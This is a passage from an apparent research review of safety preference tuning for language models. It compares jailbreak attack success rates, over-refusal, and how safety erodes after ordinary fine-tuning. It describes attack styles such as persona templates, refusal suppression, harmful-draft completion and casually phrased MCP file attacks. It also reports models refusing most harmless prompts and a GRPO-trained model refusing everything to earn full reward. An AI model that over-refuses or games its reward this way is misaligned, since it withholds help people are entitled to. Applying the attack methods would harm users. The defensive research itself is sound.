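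The filtered data also gave a lower ASR than the original data when the datasets were similar in size. With 2,000 pairs and 16 updates, ASR was 26.3% for the original data and 12.8% for the filtered data. It was 25.0% with 5,000 original pairs and 39 updates, and 0.3% with 5,406 filtered pairs and 42 updates. All of these runs used the same batch size, learning rate and number of passes.

The filtered pairs are also a subset of the original ones, and both full runs made two passes, so the larger run saw every filtered pair as often as the smaller one. Adding the other 57,688 pairs made the model easier to jailbreak. This is plausible given what those pairs contain. When both responses are harmful, DPO raises the probability of one harmful response relative to the other. When both are safe, the pair contains no harmful response for the model to learn to avoid.

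However, the data curve does not include over-refusal. Guan and colleagues measured that separately, using 250 harmless prompts that look harmful from XSTest, a public test set. They also repeated the main experiment on two larger models and added a second attack, a persona template.

| Model and training data | ASR, persona template | ASR, refusal suppression | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-1.5B**, untuned | 83.3% | 34.9% | 47.6% |
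| Original pairs | 18.5% | 9.6% | 40.4% |
| Filtered pairs | 1.3% | 0.3% | 69.2% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B**, untuned | 16.6% | 29.7% | 10.8% |
| Original pairs | 2.9% | 12.5% | 9.2% |
| Filtered pairs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| **Qwen2.5-14B**, untuned | 23.3% | 21.7% | 3.2% |
| Filtered pairs | 6.7% | 4.8% | 5.2% |

(The 9.6% for the smallest model and the 9.9% in the data curve come from separate measurements.)

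On the 1.5B model, the filtered pairs produced an over-refusal rate of 69.2%, compared with 40.4% for the original pairs. Some of their advantage in the data curve may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse anything that sounded dangerous. Unfortunately, Guan and colleagues ran the curve on the only model with this problem.

The Llama-3.1-8B results are better evidence that filtering helps. Training on the 5,406 filtered pairs stopped both attacks completely, while training on the 63,094 original pairs left an ASR of 2.9% for the persona template and 12.5% for refusal suppression. Over-refusal was nearly the same (8.8% and 9.2%) and slightly below that of the untuned model. With batches half the size on Llama, the filtered run had about 84 updates and the original run about 990, so the run with far fewer updates again did better.

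### Over-refusal by model size

Average over-refusal across the three models rose from 20.5% to 27.7%, but this average is misleading because the 1.5B model accounts for the whole increase. Its refusals rose from 119 to 173 of the 250 harmless prompts. Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 27 to 22 and Qwen2.5-14B's rose from 8 to 13, so those two changes cancel out.

The smallest model was already bad at telling harmless prompts from harmful ones before safety DPO, refusing nearly half of the harmless ones. The filtered data contain no harmless requests with a helpful answer as the chosen response, so training did nothing to discourage these refusals. A larger model may learn "refuse harmful requests" from such data, while a small one learns something closer to "refuse requests with alarming words". But three models from two families are too few to establish that size is the reason, and the two larger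 models also had twice as many updates.

General ability changed little. The largest drop on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming was six points, for the 14B model on the programming test. A developer who ran only these tests would have missed that the 1.5B model now refused more than two-thirds of harmless questions that sounded alarming.

The 14B model also gained less from the filtered pairs than the other two. It began with a fairly low ASR on both attacks but ended with the highest. Guan and colleagues trained every model on the same pairs for two passes at the same learning rate, which may have been too little training for the largest model.

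### Data curves from two other studies

Kumar and colleagues also varied the amount of data within the modest range. They used a variant of DPO that presents easy pairs before hard ones and updates the reference model between stages. They trained on half, three-quarters or all of about 8,700 pairs, then measured harmful responses on three collections of harmful requests. LLaMA-3-8B's average harmful response rates were 12.3%, 10.3% and 11.4%, so the second half of the data made almost no difference. Qwen3-8B's rates were 46.0%, 16.1% and 4.0%, still falling steeply when the data ran out. The number of updates again grew with the data, but even the smallest runs had nearly 700, so too little training is a less likely explanation for Qwen3-8B's poor result with half the data. Each result comes from a single run, but the difference between the models is large enough to suggest that there is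 no general number of pairs after which safety DPO levels off.

Gains can also continue well beyond 10,000 pairs. In *ContraSafe-VL*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used 53,101 pairs, 46% of which involve safe requests, to train models that accept images as well as text. Many questions appear twice, once with an image that makes them safe to answer and once with an image that makes them unsafe. After SFT on the same dataset, Qwen2-VL-7B had an average safety score of 87.1 out of 100. Preference tuning raised it to 87.9 with 1,000 pairs, 93.2 with 10,000, and 95.9 with 20,000. The remaining 33,000 pairs added only one more point. Over-refusal rose from 4.1% with 1,000 pairs to a peak of 8.9% with 20,000, then fell to 6.3% with the full set. On JailBreakV, a collection of jailbreaks for models that accept images, SFT had lowered the safety score from 72.5 to 54.3, and preference tuning on the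 full set raised it to 85.0. As in the other studies, Wu and colleagues kept the number of passes fixed, at one, so larger datasets also meant more updates. Their training objective also included a small SFT term and a term that compares images, so the results don't isolate the effect of standard DPO.

### Transfer between kinds of harm

Guan and colleagues tested whether refusals learned on one subject carry over to others. They trained one model each on filtered pairs about cybercrime, physical harm and toxicity (insults, discrimination, manipulation and psychological harm), and a fourth on a general mixture. Each training set had 1,500 pairs, except the one for cybercrime, for which the dataset had only 787. The training sets barely overlapped. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's average ASR under refusal suppression over three runs.

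| Tested on | Untuned | Trained on mixture | Trained on cybercrime | Trained on physical harm | Trained on toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 37.3% | 7.1% | 17.3% | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| Cybercrime | 61.2% | 24.9% | 42.3% | 24.9% | 35.8% |
| Physical harm | 40.0% | 14.7% | 21.8% | 15.6% | 16.0% |
| Toxicity | 13.3% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 3.1% |

Most of the protection carried over to a different category of harm. Training on pairs about toxicity lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on physical harm from 40.0% to 16.0%, nearly as much as training on pairs about physical harm. The model seems to have learned, or relearned, to refuse fairly generally under this attack.

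The cybercrime model was the weakest of the four even on cybercrime, where the model trained on physical harm did much better (24.9% against 42.3%). It was also the weakest or tied for weakest everywhere else. It had roughly half as many pairs and therefore roughly half as many updates (about 12 compared with 23), so the amount of training may have mattered more than the match in subject. The experiment can't rule out that the cybercrime pairs were less useful for some other reason.

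About a quarter or more of cybercrime requests still succeeded, whatever the training data. Transfer was also much weaker on Qwen2.5-14B, where 1,500 mixed pairs lowered the ASR on the mixed test only from 38.7% to 32.3%, and the cybercrime pairs didn't lower that rate at all. Each test had only 67 to 75 prompts, so differences of a few percentage points are too small to interpret.

### After training on 20,000 harmless examples

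Developers who download a safety-tuned model often train it further. To imitate this, Guan and colleagues gave the models they had tuned on filtered pairs one pass of SFT on 20,000 examples from Alpaca-Cleaned, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They did the same with the released models that had no added safety DPO. Each cell below gives the ASR before and after this SFT.

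| Model | Persona template, released model | Persona template, safety DPO | Refusal suppression, released model | Refusal suppression, safety DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 83.3% → 84.9% | 1.3% → 41.0% | 34.9% → 51.9% | 0.3% → 17.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.6% → 39.3% | 0.0% → 2.9% | 29.7% → 35.8% | 0.0% → 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.3% → 96.2% | 6.7% → 86.9% | 21.7% → 30.4% | 4.8% → 13.1% |
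| Average | 41.1% → 73.5% | 2.7% → 43.6% | 28.8% → 39.4% | 1.7% → 14.9% |

For the models with safety DPO, the average ASR rose by 41 points under the persona template and 13 under refusal suppression. The released models also became easier to jailbreak, by 32 and 11 points respectively, so most of the average rise would have happened without the added DPO. DPO's advantage over the released models shrank only moderately, from 38 points to 30 under the persona template and from 27 to 24 under refusal suppression.

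Results differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Llama-3.1-8B with safety DPO still resisted the persona template almost perfectly, even though the harmless examples made the released version more than twice as vulnerable. The 1.5B model lost about half of the protection DPO had given it against that template. The released 1.5B model is a poor baseline for measuring the damage from the harmless examples, because it was already so vulnerable that its ASR could hardly rise. On the 14B model, the harmless examples removed almost all resistance to the persona template, with or without safety DPO. The released model's ASR rose from 23.3% to 96.2%, so safety DPO did not cause the weakness, but it offered little protection against it.

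The safety training may have worn off partly because it was shorter than the training on harmless examples that followed. Safety DPO consisted of 42 updates on the smallest model and 84 on the others, while the harmless examples gave each model about 313 updates at the same learning rate. Guan and colleagues didn't vary the number of updates in either stage, so it is unclear whether a longer safety stage would have lasted better.

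Testing only plain harmful requests would have missed most of the damage from fine-tuning on harmless examples. Without a jailbreak, the 14B model with safety DPO gave harmful help on 0.3% of requests before this fine-tuning and 1.0% after. Under the persona template, its ASR rose from 6.7% to 86.9%. Developers who retest a model after fine-tuning should include jailbreaks.

Over-refusal also fell on the 1.5B model with safety DPO, from 69.2% to 32.4%, almost the same as for the released model after the same training. Some of the 1.5B model's lost jailbreak resistance may therefore come from correcting its excessive refusals. The 14B model, however, became far easier to jailbreak and also refused more harmless prompts, 10.8% compared with 5.2%.

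Other models and other harmless data give similar results. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three released models on database queries, school mathematics or dialogue summaries, and the ASR on plain harmful requests rose in all nine combinations. Mathematics raised it the least and summaries the most. On Llama 3 8B, for example, it rose from 1.5% to 7.6% after mathematics and to 30.9% after summaries.

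Guan and colleagues tried a separate monitor, which scores each finished response using the internal activations of a larger model and replaces suspicious responses with a refusal. On the fine-tuned 14B model, the monitor lowered the ASR averaged over the two attacks from 50.0% to 4.2%, while over-refusal rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. They did not try the obvious remedy of repeating the safety DPO after the harmless examples. Retraining might take even fewer resources. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, ten passes over their single safety example lowered the ASR of the model trained on summaries from 30.9% to zero, although they tested plain requests rather than jailbreaks.

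## Hardening released models with a few thousand pairs

Guan and colleagues trained on harmful requests without jailbreak templates and used the templates only for testing. In February 2025, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center tried the more direct approach of training on jailbreaks. They gave an extra round of DPO to the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-72B, which Meta and Alibaba had already put through SFT and preference tuning.

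### Pairs from a model's own failures

The team collected 2,949 harmful requests from nine public datasets, removed near-duplicates and labelled them by hand with 27 topics. They then applied 20 attack styles to the requests, most of them fixed templates such as personas, fictional framings and unusual output formats. The plain requests and the attack versions together form Egida, a dataset of 61,830 prompts.

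The team held some topics and attack styles out of training to test whether the refusals generalize. The training set covers six broad topics, including cybercrime and violent crime, and 11 attack styles. The test set covers three other topics (illegal weapons and substances, non-violent crimes, and health) and the remaining nine styles. The team deliberately put hard styles in the test set, including the two that had drawn the most unsafe responses from the released models.

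Each model then answered the training prompts, and the team kept only the prompts that drew an unsafe answer, which became the rejected response. The chosen response came from one of two unrelated models, Mistral 7B or Phi 3 Small, which received the plain request with an instruction to answer as safely as possible. A safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, screened these answers. When both answers were safe, the team used Mistral's, because Phi's were mostly one-line refusals. This produced 2,153 to 6,410 pairs, depending on the model being tuned.

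This procedure draws every pair from a prompt where the model fails. It also makes each set of pairs specific to one model, which is easy to overlook when reusing them. In the Egida pairs for Qwen-2.5-7B, Qwen supplied the unsafe answers and other models supplied the safe ones. *DOG-DPO* (2026), a later paper on selecting safety data, trains on these pairs but describes Qwen as a strong teacher model that generated them. Because the safe answers come from other models, training may also teach a model to tell safe answers from unsafe ones by style.

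### Large gains on Llama, smaller ones on Qwen

The team tested the tuned models on Egida's held-out test set and on three other sets of harmful prompts. Llama-Guard labelled each response safe or unsafe, and it agreed with human raters about 78% of the time. Two of the sets were fairly easy even for the released models, so the table shows only the Egida test set and ALERT, a collection of harmful requests that the team placed inside the test templates. The table also shows over-refusal on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that look harmful, with a broad set of about 80,000 prompts and a hard set of about 1,000. The Llama results come from the model cards that HPAI-BSC, the Barcelona research group, published with the tuned models. The Qwen results come from HPAI-BSC's *Qwen2.5 7B Instruct Egida DPO* and *Qwen2.5 72B Instruct Egida DPO*.

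| Model | ASR, Egida test | ASR, ALERT | Over-refusal, broad set | Over-refusal, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.7% → 3.8% | 44.6% → 3.8% | 3.5% → 3.7% | 32.4% → 31.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 27.4% → 0.9% | 32.0% → 0.6% | 0.8% → 34.7% | 2.2% → 35.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.1% → 32.2% | 54.4% → 41.0% | 2.1% → 2.9% | 17.5% → 24.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 23.5% → 12.5% | 32.9% → 21.0% | 1.5% → 1.6% | 10.2% → 17.0% |

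On the Egida test, ASR fell by 11 to 31 points. Llama-3.1-8B probably had the best result. Its ASR fell by almost 90% on topics and attack styles absent from the extra training, and according to HPAI-BSC its over-refusal and general ability hardly changed. Qwen-2.5-7B still gave unsafe answers to about a third of the attacked requests. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues say in their abstract that the most successful attack style worked about 5% of the time after training, but this can't be true of the Qwen models, whose averages over all styles are well above that.

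The team also trained each model on smaller amounts of data. Three of the four made most of their gains within the first 2,000 pairs, while Qwen-2.5-7B improved roughly in proportion to the amount of data, up to the full dataset. After only 1,000 pairs, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than Qwen-2.5-72B, a model nine times its size.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues conclude that model family matters more than size, but they found nothing in the developers' technical reports to explain why. Their comparison between families is reasonably fair, because models of similar size had the same batch size and learning rate. Their comparison between sizes is much weaker, because the large models had a learning rate ten times higher and batches eight times larger. A difference between the 8B and 70B models could therefore come from these settings. The learning rate for the small models was also very low, and Qwen-2.5-7B's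 steady improvement suggests that it needed more training. Guan and colleagues similarly found that Qwen2.5-14B gained less from the same pairs than Llama-3.1-8B did. An amount of training that is enough for a Llama model may therefore be too little for a Qwen model.

### More pairs or more kinds of attack

The Barcelona team tested whether a model generalizes better after training on more kinds of attack, using one to six topics and one to 12 attack styles (the 11 training styles plus, presumably, the plain requests). More variety lowered ASR slightly in some cases, but the number of pairs had a stronger effect. The team notes that this contrasts with earlier work by Mazeika and colleagues.

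The result on variety is less confounded than the result on volume. Adding pairs also adds training updates, as in the data curve from Guan and colleagues, but a developer can add topics without changing the amount of training.

Variety may also matter little here because the attack styles are so similar. Most of them put fixed text around a request that remains readable, and a model that learns to ignore one such text may ignore others without being trained on them. Still, ASR varied more between attack styles than between topics. The most successful style was different for each model, even within a family, so a developer can't assume that the attack that works best on one Llama model will also work best on another.

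The training itself was cheap. The largest of the main runs took about 1.6 hours on a single H100 (a data-centre GPU) for the small models and about 10 hours for the large ones, hence the estimates of $3 and $20. These estimates exclude generating, screening and testing responses. Across the whole project, the safety tests used about twice as much energy as the 270 training runs.

### Over-refusal and other damage

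Llama-3.1-70B has the lowest ASR in the table, but it is hard to recommend because of its over-refusal. This was stable up to about 2,000 pairs, then rose above 20% on both OR-Bench sets at close to 4,000. The released version refuses about 35% of the prompts in each set, up from 0.8% and 2.2% before tuning. Most of the drop in ASR had occurred by 2,000 pairs, so stopping there would have avoided much of the over-refusal with little loss of safety.

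Refusals may not be the only problem. HPAI-BSC reports that the model fell from 0.726 to 0.038 on a general-knowledge test that scores free-form answers by word overlap with the correct ones. Its average on tests that are mostly multiple-choice stayed the same, so it probably hadn't lost the knowledge. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues suspect that over-refusal caused the drop, but a model that refused a third of the questions and answered the rest as before would lose about a third of its score, not 95%. Either it refused far more of these questions than of the OR-Bench prompts, or its answers changed in some other way, such as becoming much longer. The drop also makes its ASR of 0.9% harder to interpret, because a judge that checks only for unsafe content counts a useless response as safe.

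Qwen-2.5-72B had the same kind of training at the same learning rate, but its free-form score barely changed (0.771 to 0.768). The settings alone therefore don't explain what happened to the Llama model, though a lower learning rate might have prevented it.

To test larger datasets, the team added prompts from three other sources and trained two of the models on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. Llama-3.1-8B, which had done well in the smaller runs, refused up to 35% of the broad OR-Bench set and 70% of the hard set at 50,000 examples. Its free-form answers also became much worse. Qwen-2.5-72B's refusal rate stayed stable even at 100,000 examples, but its scores on the mostly multiple-choice tests fell by around 10%.

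These larger runs don't isolate the effect of quantity, because the added examples were a random sample that nobody had labelled by topic, so some of the over-refusal may come from poorer data. The team concludes that performance starts to suffer at about 10,000 examples, though the threshold varies between models and was clearly lower for Llama-3.1-70B, at no more than about 4,000. The two Llamas learned to refuse most easily, and they were also the ones that went on to refuse too much.

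### Whether to mix in harmless requests

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against adding harmless requests with helpful answers, an obvious remedy for over-refusal. When they mixed Egida with general preference data in different proportions, the attack success rate was higher with every mixture than with Egida alone. They came to the same conclusion when they compared the runs by the amount of harmful data in each, so the smaller share of harmful data in the mixtures doesn't fully explain the result.

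That is good evidence that general preference data can weaken safety training, but the experiment doesn't fully support the advice. The team judged the mixtures only by ASR, whereas harmless requests should help by reducing over-refusal. The kind of harmless data also matters. In an ordinary preference pair, both responses are usually attempts to help, so the pair does not directly train the model to prefer helping over refusing. A pair that does would combine a harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one with a helpful answer as the chosen response and a refusal as the rejected one.

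In *HarDBench*, Kim, Han and Chang (2026) studied a jailbreak in which the user supplies a partly written harmful document and asks the model to edit and complete it. Their training data had 804 such drafts and about as many harmless drafts on subjects such as cooking and electronics, with the same format and similar editing instructions. They labelled refusals as chosen and completions as rejected for harmful drafts, and did the reverse for harmless ones.

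Most of their runs used Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a method related to DPO that learns from single responses labelled good or bad. Some used GRPO, and none used DPO itself. The table compares training with and without the harmless drafts. The writing score comes from WritingBench, which tests ordinary writing tasks; higher is better.

| Model and training | ASR, draft attack | Writing score |
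|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 8B**, untuned | 80.5% | 4.68 |
| KTO, harmful drafts only | 1.0% | 4.55 |
| KTO, both kinds | 5.3% | 4.63 |
| GRPO, harmful drafts only | 0.0% | 1.24 |
| GRPO, both kinds | 3.0% | 4.69 |
| **Mistral 7B**, untuned | 85.3% | 4.72 |
| KTO, harmful drafts only | 0.0% | 4.11 |
| KTO, both kinds | 0.0% | 4.74 |
| **Qwen3 8B**, untuned | 99.0% | 6.91 |
| KTO, harmful drafts only | 68.8% | 6.84 |
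| KTO, both kinds | 49.8% | 6.86 |
| GRPO, harmful drafts only | 0.5% | 4.13 |
| GRPO, both kinds | 16.8% | 6.93 |

Including harmless drafts reduced robustness somewhat in three of the five comparisons, most of all for Qwen3 8B under GRPO. This fits the Barcelona result. But without the harmless drafts, GRPO ruined both models as writing assistants, presumably because refusing everything earned the full reward. KTO did less damage, and with KTO the harmless drafts made Qwen3 8B safer, possibly because they also roughly doubled the amount of training. For a model that people want to use, the balanced data look like the better choice in nearly every case.

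Kim, Han and Chang tested ordinary writing, not harmless prompts that look harmful, so their results don't directly show how balanced data affect over-refusal. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko provide more direct evidence, since they achieved low over-refusal with harmless training prompts, although their test used the same benchmark. Neither study repeats the Barcelona experiment with suitable harmless pairs. Until someone does, a developer has more reason to include such pairs and measure both ASR and over-refusal than to leave them out.

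### How new the "unseen" attacks were

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues describe their tuned models as generalizing to unseen attack styles. The nine test styles were absent from the extra DPO, but a few closely resembled styles used in training. One earlier attack method, which disguises a request as a different kind of task, supplied two of the training styles and one of the test styles. Meta and Alibaba may also have trained their models against well-known persona templates before releasing them, in which case the extra DPO strengthened an existing defence.

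Like Guan and colleagues, the team tested only fixed attacks, so even an ASR of 3.8% is little evidence of how well the tuned model resists attackers who adjust their prompts to it. Some newer evaluations test such adaptive attacks separately. *ReSI* (2026), for example, has 2,000 test prompts similar to its training data and another 159 for adaptive attacks.

Even among fixed attacks, generalization can fail badly. In one version of their experiment, Kim, Han and Chang applied KTO to plain harmful requests in place of the drafts:

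| Model | ASR, plain requests | ASR, draft attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.8% → 1.0% | 80.5% → 59.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 47.5% → 0.0% | 85.3% → 89.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.3% → 10.5% | 99.0% → 98.5% |

Mistral 7B no longer gave a fully harmful answer to any plain request, yet the draft attack worked about as well as before. In earlier experiments by Guan and colleagues, by contrast, training on untemplated requests gave strong protection against two templates. This is likely because a template leaves the original question in place, while the draft attack replaces it with an editing task that looks quite unlike the training examples. Training on drafts led to low attack success rates on test drafts, but this doesn't show broad generalization either, since both sets of drafts came from the same four subject areas and used the same kinds of editing instruction. Egida's split tests generalization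 more strictly.

### Harmful requests that sound ordinary

Some harmful requests need no template. In *MCP Safety Training*, Halloran (2025) studied models that use the model context protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect a language model to outside tools, such as those that read and change files on a computer. An attacker can phrase a damaging file operation as a casual favour, with no alarming words. Halloran built 1,150 such requests from a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities and set aside 115 for testing.

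Halloran made 4,410 preference pairs from a training set of 1,035 of these attacks and as many harmless requests. For an attack, the chosen response was a fixed refusal and the rejected one was the harmful sequence of tool commands. For a harmless request, the chosen response used the right tools and the rejected one used the wrong ones. The number of pairs was close to Egida's, but the gains were small. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest refusal rate both before and after DPO, and that rate rose only from 23.8% to about 34%.

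Halloran's measure is much harsher than Egida's. Each model answered every request ten times, and a request counted as refused only if the model refused all ten times. The difference can be large: with an additional defence, Llama-3.1-8B refused 97% of the time on average but refused all ten times on only 79.8% of requests. The 34% is therefore not comparable with the ASRs from Barcelona. It is still a worrying figure for a model with access to someone's files, where a single success may be all an attacker needs. (Halloran's averages over all models are hard to reconcile with one another, so the results for single models are a better guide.)

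Too little training doesn't seem to be the explanation. Halloran made 15 passes through the data, and also tried 30 and 90 passes for one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Both longer runs about doubled its refusal rate, from roughly 2%, and neither did significantly better than the original 15. The data did contain useful information. When Halloran put relevant training examples into the prompt instead of changing the weights, Llama-3.1-8B refused 73.4% of the attacks all ten times. All the models still accepted nearly all harmless requests. Without a run on attacks alone, it is unclear whether the harmless pairs held back the refusals.

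The difference from Egida may come from what the models had already learned to refuse. Halloran argues that earlier safety training relied heavily on alarming phrases, and cites a case in which Llama-3.3-70B refused requests containing such a phrase but carried them out when it was removed. Egida's requests are openly harmful beneath their templates, so DPO could build on refusals the models had already learned. The models may have learned few refusals that apply to a polite request to look through some log files.

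*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports a more extreme case in a small Brazilian-Portuguese model. The developers tried DPO three times before giving the model any safety SFT, and each time it still complied with harmful requests. In one attempt, the model learned to rank nearly every training pair correctly, yet its own responses didn't change, even to prompts from the training set. According to the developers, DPO's training metrics compare two fixed responses, while the model's behaviour depends on how it begins its own response. If the model has a strong habit of complying and the dataset is small, it can learn the comparison without ever starting a refusal.

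## How responses and labels are chosen

The Brazilian developers found that a model can learn to rank its training pairs correctly without learning to refuse. How easily this happens seems to depend on who wrote the two responses in each pair and on what the label "chosen" means. For convenience, small projects often reuse a public dataset or treat a stronger model's answers as the chosen responses. Either can leave a model much less safe than you would expect from its training loss.

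### Seven sources of pairs for the same prompts

The most direct test of response sources comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*. They took six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and gave them SFT on 50,000 general examples and 50,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF. They then trained each model with DPO on the same 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, changing only how they built the pairs:

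- **Own responses:** the model writes several responses to each prompt, and a reward model picks the best as chosen and the worst as rejected.
- **Pool of six:** all six models respond to each prompt, and a reward model picks the best and the worst.
- **Pool of 11:** the same, with GPT-4o and four larger open models added.
- **Original pairs:** both responses and the label come from the dataset.
- **Dataset against own:** the dataset's chosen response is chosen, and the model's own response is rejected.
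- **GPT-4o against own:** GPT-4o's response is chosen, and the model's own is rejected.
- **Larger model against own:** a larger open model's response is chosen, and the model's own is rejected.

Every run had the same number of pairs and passes, so the amount of training can't explain the differences. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on the first 100 requests in AdvBench. GPT-4o rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

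| Source of pairs | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.1 | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own responses | 10% | 16% | 1% | 3% | 27% | 29% | 14% |
| Pool of 11 | 25% | 30% | 4% | 5% | 30% | 39% | 22% |
| Original pairs | 22% | 27% | 4% | 25% | 35% | 41% | 26% |
| Pool of six | 39% | 26% | 3% | 17% | 45% | 40% | 28% |
| GPT-4o against own | 53% | 56% | 30% | 52% | 66% | 66% | 54% |
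| Larger model against own | 47% | 50% | 33% | 62% | 69% | 68% | 55% |
| Dataset against own | 51% | 64% | 31% | 56% | 69% | 68% | 57% |

The attack success rate (ASR) was lowest for all six models when the model being tuned wrote both responses in each pair. The three options that paired the model's own response with one from another source gave much higher ASRs, all about the same. Using responses from GPT-4o, by far the strongest writer, lowered ASR barely more than using the dataset's responses, which came from much weaker models.

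The source of the responses made little difference to average scores on general ability. Wang and colleagues trained a separate set of models on 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and gave them five tests of knowledge and reasoning. For any one model, the average scores differed by at most two points between sources. Scores on individual tests varied more. With GPT-4o's responses as the chosen ones, Mistral 7B v0.3 scored 10 points lower on a knowledge test and 11 points higher on a test of common misconceptions than it did with the original pairs. A developer who looked only at the averages would have no reason to suspect that one of these recipes is dangerous for safety training.

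### Telling the writers apart

Wang and colleagues think some response sources work badly because they let the model take a shortcut. When two different models write the chosen and rejected responses, every pair differs in vocabulary, phrasing and layout as well as in safety. DPO rewards any change that widens the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, so the model can lower its loss by moving towards the style of the chosen responses and away from that of the rejected ones.

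A small shift in token probabilities is enough to make the loss for a pair low. With β = 0.1, the value used here, a margin of 30 reduces the loss to about 0.05. If both responses are 100 tokens long, training can produce that margin by making each token of the chosen response about 16% more likely and each token of the rejected one about 14% less likely. A general change of style could plausibly do that. At that margin, the pair's weight in training has also fallen to less than a tenth of its starting value, so the pair provides little further training signal for learning about harm.

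The training curves fit this account. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps and stayed there, whereas it fell slowly and remained fairly high when the model wrote its own. Wang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. It separated the GPT-4o pairs almost perfectly, but its scores for chosen and rejected responses overlapped in the self-written pairs.

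Neither result shows that the model learned style. A clean set of safety pairs could also produce the same steep curve and well-separated scores, because a refusal and a harmful answer are easy to tell apart, as they should be in safety training.

A third piece of evidence comes from comparing the classifier's loss with the ASR across all the models and sources. ASR was lowest when the pairs were moderately hard for the classifier to separate, and higher at both extremes. Wang and colleagues suggest that very similar pairs carry too weak a signal (they can also do harm of their own). This explanation is reasonable, but they came up with it after seeing the pattern, and a curve with a dip in the middle can fit many different results.

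They also tried to find and remove the shortcut. Starting from the dataset-against-own pairs, which had an attack success rate of 51%, they matched the average lengths of the chosen and rejected responses (49%), removed stray formatting (60%), and kept only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt (53%). None of this helped much. The model may have been using another cue, or several at once, but the results are also consistent with style not being the main problem.

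### Whether anyone compared the two responses

The difference may also come from how the chosen response was selected. In the four better sources, a reward model or a person compared the two responses before one was labeled as chosen. In the three bad sources, the label depended only on who wrote each response, and nobody compared them. If the model had already refused a request, its refusal could become the rejected response. Some of these models' responses were presumably refusals, since the models had been through SFT with safety data.

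Wang and colleagues describe a version of the GPT-4o and larger-model sources in which a reward model does pick the preferred response. Safety results for this version would help separate the two explanations, but their full table of safety results does not include it.

A reward model chose the winners among the model's own responses and in both pools, so comparing these three gives better evidence about which models should write the pairs. Self-written pairs still did best, with an average ASR of 14% against 22% and 28% for the pools, but this gap is much smaller than the headline one. Adding GPT-4o and the four larger models to the pool also lowered the average ASR, so strong models' responses don't seem to be harmful in themselves.

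The Barcelona team's results with Egida support the same conclusion. Their pairs also set other models' responses against the tuned model's own, yet training on them made Llama-3.1-8B much safer. The comparison is loose because the team started from a released chat model that already had plenty of refusal training. Still, the results suggest that using other models' responses is a manageable problem when someone checks, as the team did, that the chosen response is safe and the rejected one isn't.

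With 100 requests, an ASR near 50% is uncertain by about ten points either way, and the difference between 16% and 27% for Llama 3.1 8B could be due to chance. The overall ranking is more secure, since self-written pairs came first on every model and Wang and colleagues got a similar result with prompts from another dataset. There is no ASR for the models before DPO, so it is unclear whether the bad sources weakened refusals or just failed to strengthen them. The AdvBench requests are plain harmful ones with no template or suffix added, so the results are little evidence of robustness to actual attacks, even though *More is Less* describes AdvBench as a jailbreak test.

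The results also depend on the judge. Wang and colleagues also report a keyword rule, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. By that rule, the pool of 11 did best, with an average attack success rate of 36%, and the self-written pairs came second at 54%. For Mistral 7B v0.3 trained on its own responses, the rate was 68% by the keyword rule but 3% when only responses that GPT-4o rated 5 were counted. Most of that model's responses therefore contained no recognizable refusal but weren't fully harmful. They may have been evasive, useless or partly harmful. The self-written pairs also had the lowest average GPT-4o rating on all six models, so their advantage doesn't come only from the cutoff at 5.

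### "Safer" and "more helpful" are not "safe"

Human comparisons have a different weakness, in that they can favor an unsafe response or reject a safe one. While preparing their own training data, Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge the safety of responses in two existing datasets. It classified 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe. In 49,388 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human comparisons from Anthropic, it classified 87.2% of the rejected responses as safe.

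Both results follow from what the annotators were comparing. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the label marks the safer of two responses, so annotators have to pick one even when both are harmful. In HH-RLHF, according to Kumar and colleagues, "rejected" means less helpful. In their example, a user asks for a senator's home address. The rejected response politely declines, while the chosen one says "Sure, what's your question?", which reveals no address but sounds more willing. A judge could call both responses safe, yet a model trained on the pair learns to prefer sounding willing over refusing.

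Kumar and colleagues kept only the pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. From the share they kept and the two percentages above, together with the corresponding figures for the other response in each pair, it is possible to work out roughly how all the pairs divide:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
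| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

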